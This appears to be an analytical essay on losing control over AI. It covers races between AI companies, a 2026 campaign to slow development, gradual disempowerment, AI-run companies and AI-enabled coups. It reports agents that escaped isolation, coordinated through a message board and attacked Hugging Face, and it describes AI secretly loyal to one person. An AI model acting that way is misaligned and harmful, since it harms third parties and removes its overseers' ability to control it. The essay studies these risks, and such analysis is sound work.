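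A slow legal case can also influence a company before it ends. Many lawyers believe the US government's 1998 suit against Microsoft made the company more careful with young rivals, including Google, even though an appeals court threw out the order to break Microsoft up. This can't be confirmed, because no one knows how Microsoft would have behaved without the suit.

Officials who already have the authority to stop a corporation can act very quickly. The aviation regulator grounded Boeing's planes overnight. In November 2020, China halted a share sale worth more than $30 billion by the financial company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. Officials can make mistakes or act for political reasons just as quickly, which is partly why American courts are slow.

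AI incidents may happen too fast for any outside body to intervene. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. California sued four months later. The only people in a position to prevent the attack worked at OpenAI, and they had noticed the warning signs in June but let the tests continue.

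## What happens when competition and AI replace people inside institutions

OpenAI's managers had the authority to stop the tests that led to the July attack, but a company that stops while its rivals continue may fall behind. Competition can push the people in charge toward a course they would all rather avoid. If the pressure is strong enough, people could lose control even while they hold every position. AI may also replace people in those positions.

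### A race that neither company wants

Suppose two AI companies share a market that yields $100 billion in profit. If both move at the same pace, each earns $50 billion. If one moves faster, it earns $80 billion and the other earns $20 billion. Speed also makes accidents more likely, and an accident brings lawsuits and restrictions for the whole industry, so each company that speeds up costs both of them $20 billion in expected losses. The table shows one company's result in billions of dollars.

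| | Rival goes slowly | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Company goes slowly | 50 | 0 |
| Company speeds up | 60 | 10 |

A company gains $10 billion by speeding up, whatever its rival does, because it wins $30 billion of business and adds only $20 billion to its own expected losses. Both therefore speed up and earn $10 billion each, although each would earn $50 billion if both went slowly. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It would disappear if speeding up added more than $30 billion to a company's own expected losses, because each company would then earn more by going slowly.

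Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" describes the same trap with many competitors. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by $1, and a filter that prevents this costs $300 a month. If every farm uses a filter, each earns $700. An owner who removes the filter saves $300 and loses $1, but if all the owners do this, nobody earns anything. Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and workers, and laws and agreements had so far kept competition from destroying everything people value. He expected technology to weaken these protections.

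The computer scientist Andrew Critch applied the idea to AI companies in a 2021 essay on "multipolar failure", meaning disaster without a single villain. In his story, companies replace their managers with AI one department at a time. The fully automated companies trade mostly with each other, grow faster than the rest, and eventually use up resources that people need to live. Critch called this a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it would continue no matter who carried it out, since anyone who refused would be replaced by someone who did not. The safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that the story seems to require AI systems that are badly aligned with their owners, because a well-aligned assistant would warn its owner that the plan was going to ruin everybody.

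The two companies in the table choose only once, but real companies choose repeatedly. AI companies could keep each other slow by matching each other's choices, just as the two ferry companies in the pricing example could keep fares high. A company that sped up while the other stayed slow would earn 60 this year and 10 the next, instead of 50 in both years. Speeding up would therefore pay only if the company valued next year's money at less than a quarter of this year's.

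The method works only under two conditions, which AI companies may not meet. Each company must be able to see quickly what the other is doing, but training runs are secret, unlike ferry fares. Any lead must also be temporary. If a company could use AI to build better AI and make a small lead permanent, the other company would never get a chance to respond.

### The call to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao of OpenAI, quoted by Shivam in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories did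 not ask for an immediate slowdown, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many people with different views of the danger could sign.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the July attack showed that large groups of AI agents could turn on targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

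1. Outside evaluators work inside each AI company with the access of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments seek a similar understanding with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators would let each party see what the others are doing, which a matching strategy requires. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan, and that the companies were then raising large sums to build stronger systems.

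The second step conflicts with competition law, which is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts treat a plain agreement to limit output as illegal whatever its motive. If the limit is part of a genuine joint project, courts weigh its benefits against its harms. A joint safety programme that happens to delay products is therefore easier to defend than a promise to slow down together, which is legally risky.

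Former US antitrust officials disagree about how the law applies to agreements on safety. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence thinks that agreements to prevent a catastrophe are lawful because they protect competition in the long run. Roger Alford warns that the illegal agreement would be one to hold back safety measures. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for a similar agreement not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required.

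Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI within days of the essay. The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' own public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They agree that development should slow down but object to companies arranging it privately (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). The companies asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption, a request the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

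Governments did not welcome the rest of the plan either. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The United States and China are in a race of their own, and no higher authority can bind them both.

Many critics doubted that the companies were as helpless as they said. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial rivalry makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and argues that the industry should not police itself. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the exemption request a pretext for a cartel. Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix unsafe models because customers will not buy dangerous products. This argument does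 not cover the July attack, which harmed a company that was not a customer.

People who run profitable companies have an interest in saying that competition leaves them no choice, so the companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI paused part of its training and delayed its next model after the July attack. AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked new models from OpenAI and Anthropic on national security grounds, and that both companies complied until it lifted the orders. Both companies survived, so competition has not made slowing down impossible, though it does make it expensive.

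In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) called for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He also described a "race to the top", in which recruits choose the more careful company and its rivals copy its practices to win them back. He admitted that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up everyone else. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

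### How strongly competition selects

Alexander and Critch assume that competition removes companies that refuse to sacrifice anything. Real markets often remove them slowly or not at all. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, reported in a 2011 survey that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top gets almost twice as much output from the same inputs as a plant near the bottom. Both stay in business for years because customers are loyal or transport is expensive. A company that spent 5% more on human supervision would be well within that range.

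How long a careful company lasts depends on how much its caution slows its growth. If a careful company and a careless one start at the same size and the careless one grows 2% a year faster, the careful one takes 35 years to fall to half its rival's size. If the careless one grows 20% a year faster, it takes less than four. In most industries, the difference caution makes is closer to 2%. In AI development it may be more than 20%, because customers can easily switch to the best model and each generation of models helps to build the next.

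Law can also coordinate competitors that don't trust one another. In the example of the two AI companies, a rule that charged each company $11 billion for speeding up would make going slowly the better choice for both, even without an agreement. Governments did something similar with the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so no manufacturer had to give up the business while its rivals kept it. However, those manufacturers could sell substitutes for the chemicals, and AI companies that slow down would have no obvious substitute to sell.

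If a legislature can pass such a rule, the companies are not beyond human control, even though no company could reverse course alone. The AI race would be a loss of control in the strict sense only if governments could not act either. That is closer to being true of the race between the United States and China than of the race inside either country.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Laws depend on legislatures that respond to people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would keep legislatures responsive if AI did most of the work. Their argument has six claims.

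1. Economies, states and cultures are today "fairly aligned" with people, in the sense that they broadly produce what people want. Kulveit and colleagues don't mean that they always do. They mention the human trafficking industry and the tobacco companies that misled the public for decades.
2. This alignment has two sources. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people. Coffee reaches the shops because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and those wages let them buy things like coffee. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has good reason to educate them and to avoid enraging them.
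3. If AI takes over the work, both sources weaken. Strikers have no leverage over an employer who can replace them with software, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated weapon might not.
4. Some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, as when a feed earns more from habit-forming videos. AI would pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Institutions influence one another, so failure can spread. Companies use profits to change laws, and the laws raise their profits. Repairs can also backfire. A state that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income would solve one problem, but citizens would then depend on the state while the state no longer depended on them.
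6. If all of these institutions drifted away from people together, people could permanently lose the ability to influence what happens. In the worst case AI companies would outbid people for land and energy, and many people could no longer afford to live.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Managers adopt AI because it is cheaper, and those who resist lose out to competitors who adopt it, as in the two-company race. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think society could drift away from what people want even if each AI system does what its users ask. They add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

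Kulveit and colleagues say that people still influence institutions because institutions still need people, and they warn that this may change. Their thesis is often mentioned alongside the claim that corporations are already out of control, but anyone who accepts that people still have this influence has to reject the idea that control has already been lost.

Their best evidence for the third claim is the rentier state, a country that lives mostly on oil or similar revenue. Such governments tax their citizens lightly and often give them little say. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Perhaps a state needs its citizens more while becoming democratic than it does afterwards.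 The argument also has trouble explaining pensioners, who do little paid work but have great influence over government budgets. That influence might shrink if their working children lost theirs.

The fifth claim describes a feedback loop but gives no estimate of its strength. For ordinary companies, the measured returns on lobbying imply that an extra dollar of profit leads, through lobbying, to far less than another dollar of profit. A company that replaced its staff with AI could keep more of each dollar it earned and spend more of it on politics. This would strengthen the loop, but nobody has measured by how much.

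### What the figures for 2026 show

The argument assumes that institutions still depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that in the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of income, a share that has barely moved in a century. Employees' pay and benefits alone are now about half of gross domestic income, the total of all income earned in the country. The 60% figure is higher partly because it includes an allowance for the earnings of self-employed people.

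The narrower measure stood at about 58% in 1970, so most of the fall came before any company could have replaced workers with modern AI. At the average pace since then, it would take more than 300 years to reach zero. But Kulveit and colleagues expect labour's share to shrink gradually toward zero, and in their simplified model of one possible future, wages rise at first while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before AI can do every task. The slow change so far therefore fits both their view and their critics'.

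AI companies are much further along than the rest of the economy in handing work to AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in four years AI went from barely able to write a working line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. According to Shivam, AI also helps researchers analyse experiments and develop new models, though people remain in charge of the work. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

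Figures on how many businesses use AI are easier to find than figures on what they let it decide. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter counts the same as a lender whose software approves loans without review. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money AI spends without human supervision. Both measures would test their thesis more directly than wages do.

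### Why companies stop checking the work

When AI does the work, a company still has to decide whether a person should check it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of doing a task with AI is falling fast, while the cost of checking the result is not, because checking takes human time. They predict that companies will come to profit from using AI work that nobody has checked.

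Suppose an AI agent completes a task worth $50 to a company, at a cost of $2. A person could check the result for $30. Without a check, there is a 3% chance of an error that does $2,000 of damage, $200 of it to the company and the rest to outsiders.

| | Company's gain | Gain to everyone, including outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 50 − 2 − 30 = $18 | $18 |
| Unchecked | 50 − 2 − 6 = $42 | 50 − 2 − 60 = −$12 |

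The company earns more by skipping the check, although society as a whole would be better off if the work were checked. If the law made the company pay for all the damage, it would lose $12 on the unchecked work and would hire the checker. Catalini and colleagues recommend this kind of liability for the same reason. They warn against using AI to check AI, because similar systems tend to miss the same errors.

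The number of people who can check for mistakes may also shrink. Accountants and programmers learn to spot errors by doing routine work early in their careers. If AI does that work, fewer will gain the experience, and the remaining experts may be helping to train their replacements by turning what they know into training data. Robodebt showed the harm that can follow when nobody makes the ordinary enquiries, though in that case the government chose to remove the staff.

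### Companies with AI in charge

Replacing a company's leaders would go further than replacing its workers. Delaware law requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, so no corporation registered there can put an AI on its board. Other kinds of company have looser rules. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern pointed out that the owner of a limited liability company could sign an operating agreement that obliges the company to follow a program's decisions, and then leave. If the law allowed a company to exist without owners, the program would control a legal person that could own property and sign contracts.

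Critics dispute whether it does, since many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the possibility seriously in a 2018 article, "Algorithmic Entities". He argued that such companies would do best in crime, because a program cannot be sent to prison. He thought a ban would be hard to enforce because companies can move their registration to a friendlier state or country, and governments seldom know who really controls the companies they register.

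In 2021, Wyoming let certain companies be managed by programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. It required that people be able to update the programs, so they can still correct how the companies are run.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal form, the "A-corp", for companies owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents. It is meant to help courts tell which AI caused a harm, which is difficult because AI agents copy themselves, merge and vanish. Each action would need a digital certificate that only the company holds, so that a court could trace any contract or payment back to the company. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents.

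Arbel and colleagues expect these companies to become coherent agents over time. AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so managers would share control only with agents that have the same aims. Companies that chose the wrong agents would run out of money. The survivors would respond to fines because fines take away resources they want to use.

If the prediction is right, A-corps would satisfy the first part of the super-entity claim by design, because the procedures that make an ordinary company a group agent would no longer need people to follow them. Human ownership is the main safeguard, and it might be weak. Shareholders of ordinary companies already have little reason to supervise their managers, and the owner of an A-corp would have to supervise managers that work much faster. But because A-corps would be legal companies, they would be easier to punish than a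 loose group of AI agents, since a court would know whose assets to seize.

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, suggests that in institutions made up of AI agents, people should keep authority over goals and acceptable risks while agents choose the means. He also wants records that connect each agent to a person or organisation that is accountable for it.

Nobody has convincingly shown that a company without any human controller exists. LoPucki's point about registration makes one hard to rule out, because a program could control a company that looks ordinary. Known trials have been modest. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose products, set prices and dealt with suppliers. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold metal cubes for less than they cost and staff persuaded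 it to give discounts. Such a business would fail the test of running without people, since people stocked the shelves and Anthropic could end the trial at any time.

### Critics of the gradual scenario

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that the disempowerment thesis of Kulveit and colleagues leaves out resistance and describes only feedback that makes matters worse. New technology has also provoked people to push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which Jedlička thinks may make them better at organising.

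Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly. Europe has strict rules and strong protection for workers, China's government controls both companies and public debate, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. A "global and permanent" loss of influence would have to happen despite all these differences. His most original point is that people react to what they expect. If enough people believe that uncontrollable AI is coming, they may change laws or stop projects before it arrives, and so prevent it. He calls such a turning point a "social singularity".

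The campaign to slow AI development fits this description, since its supporters acted on dangers they mostly expected in the future. So far it has produced commitments, lawsuits and proposals for laws, but not a turning point. The machine-breakers are a mixed example too, because the looms stayed. Jedlička accepts that authorities may suppress resistance and so strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues had already made a related point, that an AI-equipped police force could predict and stop unrest before it had any effect. Resistance is therefore most useful early, while governments still rely on people to put it down.

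Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a different objection in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and getting people to adopt those products, which takes time. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades too, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They expect much of human work to become specifying and supervising what AI does. They also think a company that cannot control its AI will usually lose money as a result.

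The evidence of 2026 supports the claim about slow adoption better than the claim about control. Most American businesses do not yet use AI, and the labour share has changed slowly. The self-driving car company Cruise also fits this view. It lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its taxi service in 2024. However, OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to control its agents and still failed to do so in July 2026. Slow adoption would also give less protection if the AI industry itself were changing fastest, because its products could later spread all at once.

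### Everyone loses power, or a few people take it

AI could also concentrate power instead of taking it from everyone. The 2025 report "AI-Enabled Coups", by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes this danger. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom may refuse to help. AI could remove that obstacle in three ways. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys him personally. Someone could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them, and other institutions would then install those systems without knowing about the loyalty. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack or develop weapons better than anyone else could.

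Kulveit and colleagues mention the danger that a small group of people gains power, but they are more concerned that AI systems could gain it at the expense of people in general. To prevent a coup by a small group, Davidson and colleagues recommend AI that refuses to help with one, outside inspections for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several independent bodies. Those measures would do little to stop power from gradually shifting to AI systems if every system obeys its lawful owner.

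The table sets out observations that would help to tell them apart.

| Observation | If everyone is losing power | If a few people are seizing it |
|---|---|---|
| A leader orders a large cut in the use of AI | The order fails, or dependence and rivals soon reverse it | The order takes effect |
| The influence of top owners and officials | Rises at first, then falls with everyone else's | Keeps rising |
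| An inspection of how AI systems were trained | Finds no particular person whom they favour | Finds loyalty to named people, or exceptions made for them |
| Access to the most capable systems | Spreads, and helps nobody steer | Stays with a small group |
| Attempts by outsiders to inspect or share control | Meet confusion about who is responsible | Meet refusal from identifiable people |

The order to cut back is the most informative of these because it tests control directly. Owners' wealth is a poor early sign because, in the milder version of gradual disempowerment, people who own shares in AI companies grow richer while they decide less and less. Their wealth alone would make them look as if they were gaining power.

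Either outcome could also lead to the other. A government that no longer needed its citizens' labour or taxes could ignore them more easily, and its leaders could stage a coup more easily if machines had replaced the soldiers. A group that seized power with AI could come to depend on systems it did not understand and lose its power to them.

The few orders of this kind given in 2026 worked. OpenAI and Anthropic held back new models when the US government told them to, and OpenAI's training stopped when its managers paused it after the attack. The exception is the attack itself, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation organised themselves through a message board. No person gave them that aim or gained from it.
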